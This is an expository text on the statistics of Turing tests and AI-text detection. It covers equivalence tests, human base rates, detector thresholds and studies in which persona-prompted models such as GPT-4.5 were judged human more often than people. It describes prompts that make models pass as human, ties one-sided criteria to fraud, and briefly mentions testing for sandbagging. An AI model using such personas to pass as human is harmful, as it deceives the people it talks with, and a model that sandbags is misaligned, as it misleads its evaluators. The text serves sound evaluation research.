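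### Equivalence testing

To support a claim that two things are practically the same, a tester can use an equivalence test, in which the null hypothesis is that the difference is at least as large as some margin. The usual method is two one-sided tests. For example, if the tester decides that an accuracy between 40% and 60% is close enough to guessing, one test must reject the hypothesis that the true accuracy is 60% or more, and the other must reject the hypothesis that it is 40% or less.

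*Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) explains that, at the 5% level, this amounts to checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin. The interval is 90% and not 95% because each of the two tests has its own 5% risk of error. The Finnish verdicts give an interval of about 37% to 66%, which is too wide. No result from 33 games could have shown equivalence within 10 percentage points, because the interval would extend 14 points on each side even if the verdicts were evenly split. If the true accuracy were exactly 50%, the researchers would need about 215 games for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 10 points, and about 860 games for a margin of 5 points.

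The Finnish data do support a weaker claim, that the model meets Turing's standard in games lasting at least 30 minutes instead of his five. Turing predicted that interrogators would be right no more than 70% of the time. If their true accuracy were 70%, they would get 17 or fewer of 33 verdicts right only about 2% of the time.

Choosing the margin requires a judgment about how large a difference matters. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends basing it on the smallest effect of interest and specifying it in advance. Drug regulators follow a fixed convention, treating two versions of a drug as equivalent if the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of their average levels in the body lies between 0.80 and 1.25. Turing tests have no such convention. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) recommends publishing the confidence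 interval with the margin so that readers who prefer a stricter margin can apply their own.

A difference can be statistically significant and small enough to ignore. Tomek and colleagues give the example of two groups whose heart rates differ detectably, but by less than the three beats per minute that would matter. With a large enough sample, a judge's accuracy could be significantly above 50% and also equivalent to guessing, within a margin of 5 percentage points.

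The evaluators in the game-theory study pass an equivalence test with a 5-point margin, since the 90% interval for their accuracy is about 49.3% to 52.5%. This establishes that evaluators like these are close to guessing on such problems. It doesn't establish that the problems have nearly the same distribution, and the classifier's 70% accuracy shows that they don't.

*Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) proposes tests for whole distributions that use the maximum mean discrepancy, the measure of average similarity described in the previous section. The null hypothesis is that the discrepancy is at least as large as the margin. A given discrepancy is hard to interpret for a set of essays, so the paper suggests setting the margin to the smallest difference that the test could detect with a chosen power. The margin then depends on what the test can detect, which may not be what matters to the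 user. The conclusion also depends on the choice of kernel.

### Simple classifiers and expert judges

Zhang, Dellaferrera and colleagues (2022), in *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, compared human and machine judges on a larger scale. They collected answers from 549 people and 26 AI systems in six language and vision tasks, then ran 25,650 trials in which 1,126 people and 10 AI judges decided which answers were human. The AI judges were mostly support vector machines, simple classifiers that separate two groups with a boundary. For four of the tasks, the table shows the average of each judge's accuracy on human answers and on machine answers.

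| Task | People | Simple classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Captioning an image | 57% | 78% |
| Conversation | 57% | 66% |
| Naming objects in an image | 58% | 81% |
| Eye movements over an image | 57% | 80% |

In the conversation task, the classifier saw only single sentences, while people read the whole exchange. In a word-association task, people were right 53% of the time and the classifiers did far better. People did better than the classifiers only when judging estimates of an image's dominant colour. People and classifiers also had difficulty with different machines. Among the conversation systems, Blenderbot was the hardest for people to detect and the easiest for the classifier.

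The comparison favours the classifiers, because they trained on labelled answers while people received no feedback. In the word-association experiment, the classifiers also received each word as a list of numbers (an embedding) produced by a language model, and some of the same models had generated the associations. A classifier using a model's own embeddings identified that model's associations almost perfectly, so Zhang and colleagues averaged over several embeddings. When they tested the classifiers on systems absent from the training data, the classifiers still beat people at captions and word associations but did slightly worse in conversation.

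Zhao and colleagues found a similar gap with newer models. They paired human and AI answers to questions about short stories involving lies, irony or misunderstanding, and asked more than 3,800 people to judge one pair each. A classifier that compared 12 features of the two answers, such as length, typing errors and punctuation, correctly identified the sources in 98.3% of pairs with GPT-4 and 92.5% with GPT-5. People did much worse, especially with GPT-5. They still treated length as a clue, although GPT-5's answers, unlike GPT-4's, weren't much longer than people's. They also made little use of punctuation and typing errors, which had become more informative.

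The wording of the question also mattered. Each pair contained one human answer and one AI answer, so finding one also identifies the other. But on a sensitivity scale where 0 is guessing, people scored 0.77 when asked to find GPT-5's answer and 0.27 when asked to find the human's. GPT-5 scored about 2 on both tasks when it was the judge.

Experience with language models can make an even larger difference. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025), five people who often used language models for writing flagged 92.7% of AI-generated articles and 3.3% of human-written ones as AI-generated. Four people who did not use them for writing flagged 56.7% of the AI-generated articles and 52.5% of the human-written ones. If all the participants had been like these four, the two kinds of article would have seemed nearly indistinguishable.

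Results like these support the argument that only expert judges give an informative test. In one of Cicero's dialogues, a speaker points out that experienced poultry keepers can tell apart eggs that look the same to everyone else. If experts can reliably identify a machine, its output differs from human output no matter how many novices it fools. If a machine's success would fade as the public got used to chatbots, that success is partly due to the public's inexperience.

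In 1952, Turing required that a machine fool a considerable share of a jury "who should not be expert about machines" (quoted by Kabbach). *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) suggests two reasons for choosing non-experts. The first is that Turing thought experts were biased against machines, because people tend to decide that a task never needed intelligence once a machine can do it. The second is that ordinary judges would show when the general public had changed its mind about machines.

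The argument for using experts holds when the question is whether two distributions are equal, because one judge who can tell them apart is enough to show that they differ. Tests with ordinary judges are still informative. Someone who wants to know how many bank customers a chatbot could deceive should test bank customers. Experts are also only a better approximation to the best possible judge than ordinary people are, so a classifier may succeed where experts fail.

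Judges also do better when they can question the players. Zhang and colleagues ran a live version in which each judge chose the questions and compared answers from a person and GPT-3.5. The judges identified the machine every time. Rahimov and colleagues compared two versions of the test. In the simple version, judges chatted with a single partner for two minutes. The longer version had five minutes of chatting with two partners side by side, a quiz on the instructions and a bonus for a correct verdict. A standard language model passed the simple version and failed the longer one. Because the versions differed in several ways, the experiment doesn't show which change helped the judges.

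### Differences that do not matter

In Zhang and colleagues' live test, the human players typed on phones. The researchers delayed the model's replies and limited their length, but differences in timing and length remained. A judge who noticed them could identify the machine without learning anything about how well it converses. The two sources really do differ, so such a result is not a false positive, but the difference may be irrelevant to the tester's question. Likewise, a test can distinguish evaluation transcripts from deployment transcripts because different models wrote them.

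One remedy is to match the samples on the unwanted factor. Zhao and colleagues kept only correct answers, so judges couldn't identify the AI by whether it made mistakes. In the Finnish test, the software gave the model the length of the human's answer and instructed it to write about as much. Segersven and Henttonen acknowledge that this may have helped the model pass, and suggest running the test with and without the length information to find out. Matching also works only for factors the tester has thought of.

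Normalising, as in the game-theory study, removes many surface differences by rewriting every item in the same style. A tester can also train a control classifier only on the unwanted features. Suppose a classifier trained on the full text is 80% accurate. If a control classifier trained only on text length reaches 79%, the difference between the samples may be almost entirely in length. If it reaches only 55%, the full-text classifier must be relying mainly on something else.

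Zhang and colleagues compared human and machine answers on word length, sentence length, punctuation and parts of speech, and found no clear, systematic differences. This makes it less likely that their classifiers relied on these features, but comparing features one at a time can miss differences in how they combine. A control classifier trained on the features together would be a stronger check.

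*Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* shows that reducing some differences can leave others for a classifier to detect. On Twitter, the numbers of hashtags and emoji were initially among the best clues to AI-written replies. The researchers then gave the models examples of each user's writing and relevant earlier posts, and in some configurations trained them further. The main classifier's accuracy typically fell by about 10 percentage points, and average word length became the most important clue. Next, they had each model write 20 replies and kept the one that another classifier considered most human. This usually lowered accuracy by a further 5 to 10 points, but never to 50%. The chosen replies were also less similar in meaning to what the real users had written, so the models had become harder to detect partly by departing from what people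 said.

The main objection to normalising is that it can erase a real difference. Helm and colleagues point out that processing the items can never improve the best possible judge's performance, because a judge with the original items could always apply the same processing. It can easily make that performance worse. If a tester cut every reply in the previous section's chat example to the same length, the only difference between the people and the machine would vanish. In the game-theory study, the evaluators never saw anything that Gemini left out of its summaries, such as a professor's humour or an unusual way of introducing a concept.

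After normalising, finding a difference therefore establishes more than finding none. If a test still finds a difference, the original items must differ too, provided the normaliser treated both samples in the same way. If it finds none, the tester has learned only about the content that normalising kept. The same caution applies to any test that examines only finished answers, since people and machines can give the same answers by different processes.

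Which differences are irrelevant depends on the purpose of the test. Typing errors helped to separate people's answers from GPT-5's in Zhao and colleagues' experiment. The errors are not evidence of whether GPT-5 understood the stories, but a website trying to block automated accounts would want to use them. Testing the samples both before and after normalising shows how much of the detectable difference the normaliser removed. Users can then decide whether that part matters for their purpose.

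## Human base rates as the reference point

People don't convince every judge that they are human, so a machine that conversed exactly as people do wouldn't either. The machine should be compared with the rate at which people convince judges in the same test, which depends partly on how the test presents the players.

### One player or two

Suppose a judge talks to one player at a time and says whether that player is human. Let h be the share of people whom the judge calls human, and m the share of games in which the judge calls the machine human. If the machine behaves exactly like the people, m equals h, whatever h is. A suspicious judge might call 40% of people human, and a trusting one 90%. A machine with a pass rate of 50% would then be called human more often than people are by the suspicious judge, and much less often than people are by the trusting one.

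As with any classifier, the difference h − m gives a lower bound on the total variation distance between people and the machine.

When a judge sees a person and a machine together and must pick one as the human, the reference rate for picking the machine is 50%. If the two behave identically and are placed at random, the judge is equally likely to pick either, however suspicious the judge is. A rate far above 50% also indicates a difference between them, such as the 73% that Jones and Bergen (2025) recorded for GPT-4.5 in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*.

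In IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot interprets Turing's main message in his 1952 broadcast as being that we should not hold computers to a higher or different standard than people.

### GPT-4 in 2024

Jones and Bergen (2024) used the one-player format in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*. The study shows how much a verdict can depend on the reference, although GPT-4 is now an old model. Each of 402 interrogators had a text conversation of up to five minutes with a person, GPT-4, the older GPT-3.5 or ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. Jones and Bergen prompted the two GPT models to play a laconic young person who used slang and made spelling mistakes, and delayed the models' replies to imitate typing.

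Each kind of player took part in about 100 games. The interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human in 54% of its games, GPT-3.5 in 50%, ELIZA in 22% and actual people in 67%.

| Reference | Where it comes from | GPT-4's 54% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | Turing's forecast that interrogators would be right no more than 70% of the time | Higher |
| 50% | Guessing | No significant difference (p = 0.42) |
| 67% | People in the same experiment | 13 points lower |
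| 100% | A player who convinces everyone | Far lower, like the people's rate |

*The importance of a human viewpoint on computer natural language capabilities* (Warwick and Shah, 2016) used the 30% mark for tests held at the Royal Society in 2014. Jones and Bergen consider that mark arbitrary and prefer 50%, because at that rate interrogators do no better than chance at identifying the machine. But interrogators who were guessing would also judge people to be human half the time, and Jones and Bergen's interrogators did so 67% of the time. Their accuracy was about 57% when people and GPT-4 are given equal weight.

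The study's evidence for the 13-point gap is weaker than it appears. Jones and Bergen report p = 0.017 for the comparison between people and GPT-4, but the pass rates and group sizes give about 0.05. The reported figure matches a comparison between people and GPT-3.5. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) describes an earlier, larger experiment on a public website, which gives stronger evidence that people pass more often than GPT-4. Interrogators there judged people human in 66% of 793 games and GPT-4 in 49.7% of 855 games with its best prompt. With its worst prompt, GPT-4's pass rate was 6%, so a pass rate depends on the prompt as well as the model.

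Comparing a machine with a human rate takes more data than comparing it with a fixed number, because the human rate is also estimated from a sample. If the machine's true rate were 10 points below the 67% for people, a test with 100 games each for people and the machine would detect the difference only about three times in ten. Reaching 80% power would take about 370 games each.

Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to check whether the experiment could detect a machine at all, since failing to find a difference from 50% proves little by itself. They decided in advance that GPT-4 could pass only if ELIZA's rate was significantly below 50%, which it was. However, ELIZA is an easy case because its rate was 28 points below 50%. With 100 games, the test would miss a machine with a true rate of 40% about half the time.

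In *Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?*, Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Muttreja and colleagues (2026) checked sensitivity by giving some judges a hint. Fifty psychology students classified 20 doctor-patient dialogues, and GPT-4o had written the patient's lines in half of them. Half the students first read that computers tend to be more formal and avoid fillers such as "um".

Without the hint, students judged 78% of the human dialogues and 68% of the model's dialogues to be human. The model's rate was well above 50% but ten points below the human rate, a gap that chance could explain in a sample of this size. With the hint, the rates were 85% and 48%. The dialogues were the same, so the students without the hint had missed a difference between the human and model dialogues.

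### Why people fall short of 100%

Jones and Bergen suggest that people are easy to recognise when machines are poor, and that judges suspect more people of being machines as their opinion of machines rises. Judges' expectations about the mix of players probably also matter. In the 2024 study, only a quarter of the interrogators talked to a person, but interrogators gave the verdict "human" in 48% of all games. The instructions told them only that they would meet a person or an AI. Had they known the true share, they would probably have said "machine" more often, which would have lowered the pass rates of both people and machines. In the 2023 experiment, Jones and Bergen discarded 2,104 games in which the interrogator had met only machines in the previous three games, because such interrogators had begun to assume that the next player would also be a machine.

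Some people also give judges little evidence that they are human. Warwick and Shah, in *The Future of Human-Machine Communications*, reproduce conversations from tests at Bletchley Park in 2012. One hidden person claimed to have no name and never to have been to Bletchley Park, and the judge took them for a machine. Kevin Warwick was also a hidden human, and none of his six judges recognised him as human. In one of his conversations he referred to *The Good Life*, a British sitcom that the judge apparently didn't know. The game may also change how people behave. Kabbach argues that players act as they think a normal person should, which may differ from how they normally act.

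### Which people form the baseline

How often people pass as human depends on who is being judged and who is judging. In *Human or Machine? A Preliminary Turing Test for Speech-to-Speech Interaction*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) played recorded dialogues to 397 participants, who judged one speaker in each. Participants judged human speakers to be human 87% of the time in English but only 70% in Chinese. Differences between the recordings may explain part of this gap, since some of the human dialogues came from existing collections. The nine AI systems scored between 7% and 31%, below the human rate in both languages. A system that scored 75% in both would beat people in Chinese but not in English.

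Evidence on what makes a good judge is mixed. In the speech test, the participants most familiar with AI were right 78.8% of the time and the least familiar 64.2%, and younger people did better than older ones. Age had a similar effect in the 2024 text study. Knowledge of language models made no difference in that study, although it had helped in 2023. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026), which reuses data from a later test with two players, reports no consistent link between accuracy and age, knowledge of language models or chatbot use. Practice had a clearer effect in the 2023 experiment, where interrogators became more accurate as they played more games.

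Shared background matters because, as Kabbach points out, judges and players need roughly the same idea of what is normal. Segersven and Henttonen cite earlier imitation games in which second-generation Finnish Somalis raised in Finland struggled to pass as majority Finns. A test of whether a machine can pass as a member of a particular community needs a baseline from members of that community, with other members as judges.

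Whether the judges know the person can matter even more. In *Individual Turing Test* (2026), language models imitated one person's answers using that person's data. Strangers chose some of the imitations at least as often as the real answers, while acquaintances chose the real answers most often. Only five strangers and seven acquaintances took part, so the result is suggestive at best.

The baseline sample should match the people the machine is supposed to resemble. In the virtual patient study, resident doctors playing patients produced the human lines, so the 78% pass rate applies to them. Real patients might score higher or lower.

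In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose basing claims about people in general on a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. These adults should take the test under the same conditions as the AI system, with the same instructions, response format and tools. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations of AI models, evaluators should report the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited and how much time they had.

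Few benchmark papers give such details. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of 101 reports on benchmarks for models that interpret images. Only 49 had a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit and only one stated the screen resolution. Without this information, a reader can't tell whether a low human score is due to a hard task or to a small screen and a short time limit.

Baselines also go out of date as people form ideas about what machines sound like. According to *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), reviewers in online marketplaces have begun to use "AI-generated" to criticize formulaic writing in general, whatever its origin. They cite poor grammar as evidence of AI, whereas the frequent ChatGPT users described in the previous section cited flawless grammar. *LLM or Human?* (2026) found that readers who did not know how a research abstract had been written often suspected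 AI even when a person had written all of it. It also notes that the cues these readers relied on, such as word choice, can reflect an author's language background.

Later tests therefore cannot treat a human pass rate of 67% from 2024 as a constant. Li and colleagues recommend periodic recalibration. The safest course is to have the same judges assess people and machines in the same period.

### Panels that contain only people

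Judges who know that a machine is present will look for one. To measure how often they mistake people for machines, a tester can include some panels with no machine. This works only if judges can label every player human.

Shah and Warwick's *Distinguishing AI from Male/Female Dialogue* describes a 2008 contest with 96 paired conversations, 24 of which had a person on both sides. One judge took an international student for a machine and explained that the student had "missed some questions". The student had often returned the judge's questions instead of answering them. In 12 of the 24 pairs, the judge recognised at least one person as human but got that person's sex wrong, the kind of error Turing's original game was meant to count.

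In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026) put people and language models into four-member chat rooms for three minutes, without telling them how many of each were present. Everyone was then asked to name the humans. This could provide a human base rate for group conversations, but only 17 people took part. The paper also defines its 66% recall figure in two incompatible ways, so it is unclear whether participants identified 66% of the people or 66% of the machines.

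A post on the forum LessWrong, *Does the Adversarial Turing Test Exist?*, sketches a design in which some panels contain three people and an AI system and others contain four people. Judges may flag any number of players as AI. The AI's flag rate can be compared with the rate at which judges flag people in the human-only panels. Both rates have to be calculated per player rather than per panel. If judges flag each person 20% of the time, independently, 59% of the human-only panels will contain at least one false alarm.

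### Setting a threshold from human scores

A detector that produces scores also needs a human reference. The tester runs the detector on human items of the kind it will screen, excluding any used to train it, and sets the threshold so that only the accepted share of these items scores above it.

For example, with 1,000 human essays and an accepted false positive rate of 1%, the threshold is the tenth-highest score. A new human essay from the same population is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the combined ranking, so its probability of scoring above the threshold is 10/1,001, or just under 1%. The tester needs machine-written essays only to measure the detection rate, which is the share of them that score above the threshold.

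The ranking also gives a p-value for a single essay. If four of the 1,000 human essays score at least as high as the suspect one, its p-value is 5/1,001, or about 0.5%. As the first section explained, this is not the probability that a person wrote the essay.

A threshold based on a sample is only approximately right. With 1,000 human essays, the true false positive rate will usually lie between 0.5% and 1.7%. With only 100 essays and the highest score as the threshold, the true rate could easily be anywhere from almost zero to 3.6%. A tester who wants 95% confidence that the true rate is no more than 1% can use the highest score among 299 human essays. If 1% of human essays exceed a given score, the chance that none of the 299 do is 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. This stricter threshold will usually catch fewer machine essays.

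These figures assume that the new writers resemble the reference sample. Suppose human scores follow a bell curve, and people writing in a second language score half a standard deviation higher on average. A threshold that wrongly flags 1% of the reference group would flag 3.4% of the second-language writers. Detectors of AI-written text may therefore need different thresholds for different kinds of text, and a test for sandbagging needs a reference group of honest models instead of people.

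### How many flags are right

As the essay detector in the first section showed, the share of flagged items that are machine-made depends on prevalence. If d is the detection rate, f the false positive rate and p the prevalence, that share is

dp / (dp + f(1 − p)).

Suppose a detector catches 90% of machine-written essays and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. If 1% of 10,000 essays are machine-written, the detector flags 90 of the 100 machine essays and 99 of the 9,900 human essays, so about 48% of its flags are correct. If 5% are machine-written, it flags 450 of the 500 machine essays and 95 of the 9,500 human essays, so about 83% of its flags are correct.

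Errors in the threshold affect this result. At a prevalence of 1%, about 65% of the flags would be right if the actual false positive rate were 0.5%, but only 35% would be right if it were 1.7%. A threshold set from 1,000 human essays could plausibly produce either rate. For 95% of the flags to be right at this prevalence, the detector could wrongly flag only about one human essay in 2,100 while still catching 90% of the machine essays. Establishing such a low rate with 95% confidence would take more than 6,000 human essays.

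A second test can help if its errors are independent of the first one's. If its error rates were also the same, about 99% of the essays that both tests flagged would be machine-written, even if only 1% of all essays were. But two detectors are likely to misclassify essays by the same people, such as those whose prose is unusually regular, so the real figure would be lower.

Estimating prevalence, p, also requires the human false positive rate, f. The share of all items that a detector flags is dp + f(1 − p), so p = (share flagged − f)/(d − f). If the detector in the example flags 5% of a large collection, about 4.5% of the collection is machine-written. If it flags 1%, human false positives alone would account for all the flags.

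The same arithmetic applies to human judges. The interrogators in the 2024 study judged GPT-4 to be a machine in 46% of its games and judged people to be machines in 33% of theirs. If one in ten users of a website were GPT-4 with the same prompt, and similar interrogators questioned every user for five minutes, only about 13% of the users they identified as machines would be machines.

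## Being judged human more often than people are

Judges sometimes take a machine for human more often than they take people for human. This sounds like a perfect imitation, but a pass rate above the human rate is as much a sign of difference as one below it. For a game with one person and one machine, the argument runs as follows:

1. If the person and the machine behave identically and take their places at random, a judge picks the machine as the human half the time.
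2. Judges picked the machine significantly more than half the time.
3. The machine and the people therefore do not behave identically.
4. Anyone who knows which way the judges err can reverse their verdicts, and will then identify the machine more than half the time.

The first step holds whatever the judge believes. Suppose a judge wrongly thinks that real people never use full stops. If both players use them equally often, this belief will lead the judge to pick each player equally often. A false belief can move the rate away from 50% only if the players differ in the feature the belief is about.

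### The three-player test

The best-known result of this kind comes from a three-player test that Jones and Bergen reported in a 2025 preprint. The journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), adds a third experiment with longer games.

The first two experiments used 126 psychology undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a service that recruits paid participants. Each person played eight rounds, four as judge and four as the hidden human. The judge exchanged messages with a person and an AI system on a split screen for up to five minutes, then said which they thought was human. After exclusions, 1,023 games remained, with a median length of eight messages.

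Jones and Bergen tested OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, each with two prompts. The basic prompt told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the judge it was human, and gave it the rules and recent news. The persona prompt also told it to play an introverted 19-year-old who likes video games, uses some slang, never ends a sentence with a full stop and mostly answers in fewer than five words. They chose this persona after trying five prompts and seven models in an exploratory study.

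With the persona, judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of its games and LLaMa in 56%. With the basic prompt, they picked GPT-4.5 in 36%, LLaMa in 38% and GPT-4o in 21%. They picked ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot, in 23%.

In the third experiment, 205 new Prolific participants played 396 games, each with a fixed length of 15 minutes. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. Judges picked GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time, LLaMa 56% and ELIZA 17%. Because the model changed along with the time limit, the drop from GPT-4.5's 73% to GPT-5's 59% does not show that longer games help judges. The comparison is cleaner for LLaMa, whose rate among Prolific judges fell from 65% in the short games to 56% in the long ones, but chance could explain that difference (p = 0.11).

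Other three-player tests have had the opposite result. GPT-4-Turbo failed in *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025), which set no time limit. According to Rahimov and colleagues, the judges identified it as the machine 97% of the time. That test used an older model, so it does not contradict the later results.

### Reversing the verdict

If judges pick GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, they are right 27% of the time, so reversing every verdict would be right 73% of the time. In 100 games, guessing produces 50 correct verdicts on average, with a standard deviation of 5, so 73 is 4.6 standard deviations from chance. Judges picked GPT-4.5 in 185 of the 254 actual games, which is 7.3 standard deviations from chance.

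The size of the difference is harder to estimate, because judging a pair is easier than judging one player. If judges rate each player separately and the ratings follow bell curves of equal width, 73% on pairs corresponds to about 67% on single players. The total variation distance between GPT-4.5's conversations and people's would then be at least a third.

A reversal chosen after seeing the results could fit them by chance, so it needs a test on new games. The Prolific games can serve as that test because the undergraduates played first, and they picked GPT-4.5 as the human 69% of the time. An observer who learned from those earlier games to reverse the verdicts would have been right in 111 of the 147 games with Prolific judges, or 76%.

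For LLaMa the same procedure would have failed. The undergraduates picked it as the human 45% of the time and the Prolific judges 65%, a gap too large to put down to chance (p = 0.002). An observer who had learned from the undergraduates' games to trust judges' verdicts would have been right about the Prolific judges' games only 35% of the time. Averaging the two groups gives 56%, which looks close to a perfect match but hides this difference. A reversal rule is therefore specific to a particular machine, prompt and group of judges.

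### Deceiving judges and matching people

Passing a Turing test can mean two things. Under a one-sided criterion, a machine passes unless judges pick it as the human significantly less than half the time. This criterion suits questions about deception, such as whether a fraudster could use the machine to pose as a person. A rate of 73% is then a better result than 50%, and 100% is better still.

On a two-sided criterion, a machine fails if it is judged human significantly more or less than 50% of the time. This suits questions about whether the machine behaves as people do, for example when a researcher wants to use it in place of human participants.

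Turing's paper contains both a two-sided and a one-sided criterion. His original question, whether the interrogator will be wrong "as often" with a machine as with a man, is about equal error rates. His forecast that interrogators would be right no more than 70% of the time sets only an upper limit on their accuracy.

The table applies both criteria to the results of Jones and Bergen.

| AI player | Judges and time limit | Picked as human | Passes one-sided test | Passes two-sided test |
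|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | Undergraduates, 5 min | 69% | Yes | No |
| GPT-4.5, persona | Prolific, 5 min | 76% | Yes | No |
| LLaMa, persona | Undergraduates, 5 min | 45% | Yes | Yes |
| LLaMa, persona | Prolific, 5 min | 65% | Yes | No |
| LLaMa, persona | Prolific, 15 min | 56% | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5, persona | Prolific, 15 min | 59% | Yes | Borderline |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | Undergraduates, 5 min | 28% | No | No |
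| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | Prolific, 5 min | 42% | Yes | Yes |

A "yes" in the last column means only that the test found no difference. None of these three results would pass an equivalence test with a margin of 10 percentage points. The last one comes from only 76 games, so a one-sided test would miss a true rate of 40% about half the time. The Finnish test by Segersven and Henttonen has the same weakness, but its split was almost even, so there is nothing to reverse.

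Jones and Bergen had worried in their 2023 paper that passing requires confirming a null hypothesis. A rate significantly above 50% removes this problem for the one-sided criterion, because it is positive evidence that judges could not pick out the person. They therefore describe it as a much stronger test of the model's ability. They are right if the claim is about deception, but the same result refutes the claim that the model is indistinguishable from people.

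Rahimov and colleagues take the two-sided view, writing that a machine "should never 'outperform' humans" in such a test. They add that if judges score below 50%, the experiment was run incorrectly. This doesn't follow, since judges will also score below 50% in a well-run experiment if they misread a real difference. They also object that Jones and Bergen neither paid judges for correct answers nor quizzed them on the instructions, and that judges failed to recognise even ELIZA in about a quarter of its games. But careless judging pulls every rate towards 50%, so it could help explain why ELIZA scored as high as 23% but not why GPT-4.5 scored 73%.

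### Judges who only read the conversation

In a *displaced* Turing test, the judge reads a transcript of someone else's game. In an *inverted* test, an AI model is the judge. Both have produced further cases of AI systems being judged human more often than people are, but in both, a judge's bias can be mistaken for such a result.

Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, used 500 transcripts from the 2023 website experiment, half of them with human players. The original interrogators had correctly judged whether the player was human in 64.8% of these. When 109 undergraduates read 50 transcripts each, they were right 48.6% of the time. They judged the best GPT-4 player to be human 78% of the time, compared with 58% for the human players.

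The AI judges did worse. GPT-4 judged the best GPT-4 player to be human 71% of the time and actual people only 35%. Its overall accuracy was 36.4%, and GPT-3.5's was 31.4%. Rathi and colleagues concluded that these models are poor at telling human conversation from AI conversation, but the figures support a different reading. Reversing every verdict would give GPT-4 an accuracy of 63.6% and GPT-3.5 one of 68.6%. The second figure is above the interrogators' and level with the 69% of the best statistical detector in the study, which measures how probable a text is compared with slightly altered versions of itself. GPT-3.5 could separate the two kinds of transcript fairly well, but it attached the labels the wrong way round. (The comparison is a little generous to both methods, because the detector's cut-off and the reversal come from the same 500 transcripts that measure their accuracy.)

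The readers and the original interrogators in that study came from different populations. Rathi, Bergen and Jones (2025), in *Judging the Judges*, recruited both from one pool of students, and the gap in accuracy nearly closed. Interrogators were right 64% of the time and readers 60%, not a significant difference. Readers still judged the best player, GPT-4o instructed to write informally and make spelling mistakes, to be human 84% of the time, compared with 73% for actual people.

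GPT-4o was also a judge in this study, and judged the same player to be human 95% of the time. It judged people to be human 92% of the time, so most of the 95% reflects a readiness to call anyone human, not a larger reversal. A judge who always answered "human" would be wrong about every machine, but reversing its answers would not help distinguish machines from people. Similarly, the nine AI judges that Li and colleagues tested on recorded speech had an average accuracy of 45%, compared with 73% for people, but several of them had called most dialogues human.

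Forcing a choice between two answers removes this bias, and Zhao and colleagues used that design with both people and GPT models as judges. On a sensitivity scale where 0 is guessing and negative values mean reversed verdicts, GPT-4 scored 0.79 when asked to find the AI's answer and −1.11 when asked to find the human's. It used length as a clue and tended to pick the longer answer in both tasks. This helped it find the AI but misled it when looking for the human, because GPT-4's answers were longer than people's. Reversing its verdicts in the second task would have raised its score to 1.11, close to people's 1.10. GPT-5's verdicts did not need reversing.

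### Poems and faces

Readers of poetry also make this error, by a small but consistent margin. Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry*, collected 16,340 judgements of whether a poem was written by a person or an AI, and 46.6% were right. According to Smithsonian Magazine, 1,634 people each read five poems by a famous poet and five that ChatGPT-3.5 had written in that poet's style.

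The result is 8.7 standard deviations below chance if every judgement is independent, and still 2.7 below if each reader's ten answers carried only as much information as one. The title's "indistinguishable" is therefore wrong in the statistical sense, although reversing every verdict would make only 53.4% of them correct. Porter and Machery suggest that readers found the AI poems easier to understand, liked them better, and mistook the complexity of the human poems for incoherence produced by a machine. A more critical reader can draw the opposite conclusion from the AI poems' simplicity, as the computer scientist Ernest Davis seems to in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024).

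Reversing people's verdicts can leave much information unused, as a study of faces shows. In *AI Hyperrealism*, Miller, Steward and colleagues (2023) showed 124 White American adults 100 White faces each. Half were photographs of real people, and half were made by StyleGAN2, an image generator. Participants judged 65.9% of the AI faces and 51.1% of the real ones to be human. Reversing these verdicts would give an accuracy of about 57%.

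The researchers then asked another 610 people, who did not know that any faces were artificial, to rate them on 14 qualities such as symmetry, familiarity and memorability. A random forest trained on the average ratings correctly classified 94% of the faces as AI-generated or human. People could therefore see most of the differences between the two kinds of face but misinterpreted them. The earlier participants who misjudged more of the AI faces also tended to be more confident in their judgments of them.

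This excess does not appear for all synthetic material. Miller and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment and found it for White faces (69.5% against 52.2%) but not for other faces (50.5% against 51.3%). They attribute this to StyleGAN2's training data, in which about 69% of the faces were White. Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, used a racially mixed set of faces from a newer kind of generator, and their participants were right 65.5% of the time. The participants had also seen labelled examples and practised with feedback, so the generator may not be the only reason. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* reports no excess for cloned voices either.

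### Unknown reversals, stereotypes and learning

Two sources differ if some rule can separate them, whether or not a given judge knows the rule. But a reversal doesn't help a judge who doesn't know about it. Someone chatting with GPT-4.5 has no reason to distrust their impression, and telling them that the two distributions differ doesn't protect them. This objection is correct about deception, which is why the one-sided criterion exists.

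Anyone with labelled games can also learn the rule from a small number of them. If judges pick a machine as the human 73% of the time, the majority verdict in 11 games will show the direction of their error about 95% of the time. For GPT-5's 59%, it would take about 80 games. A website could therefore collect its users' verdicts on known accounts and learn to reverse them, as long as the machine's operator doesn't change the prompt.

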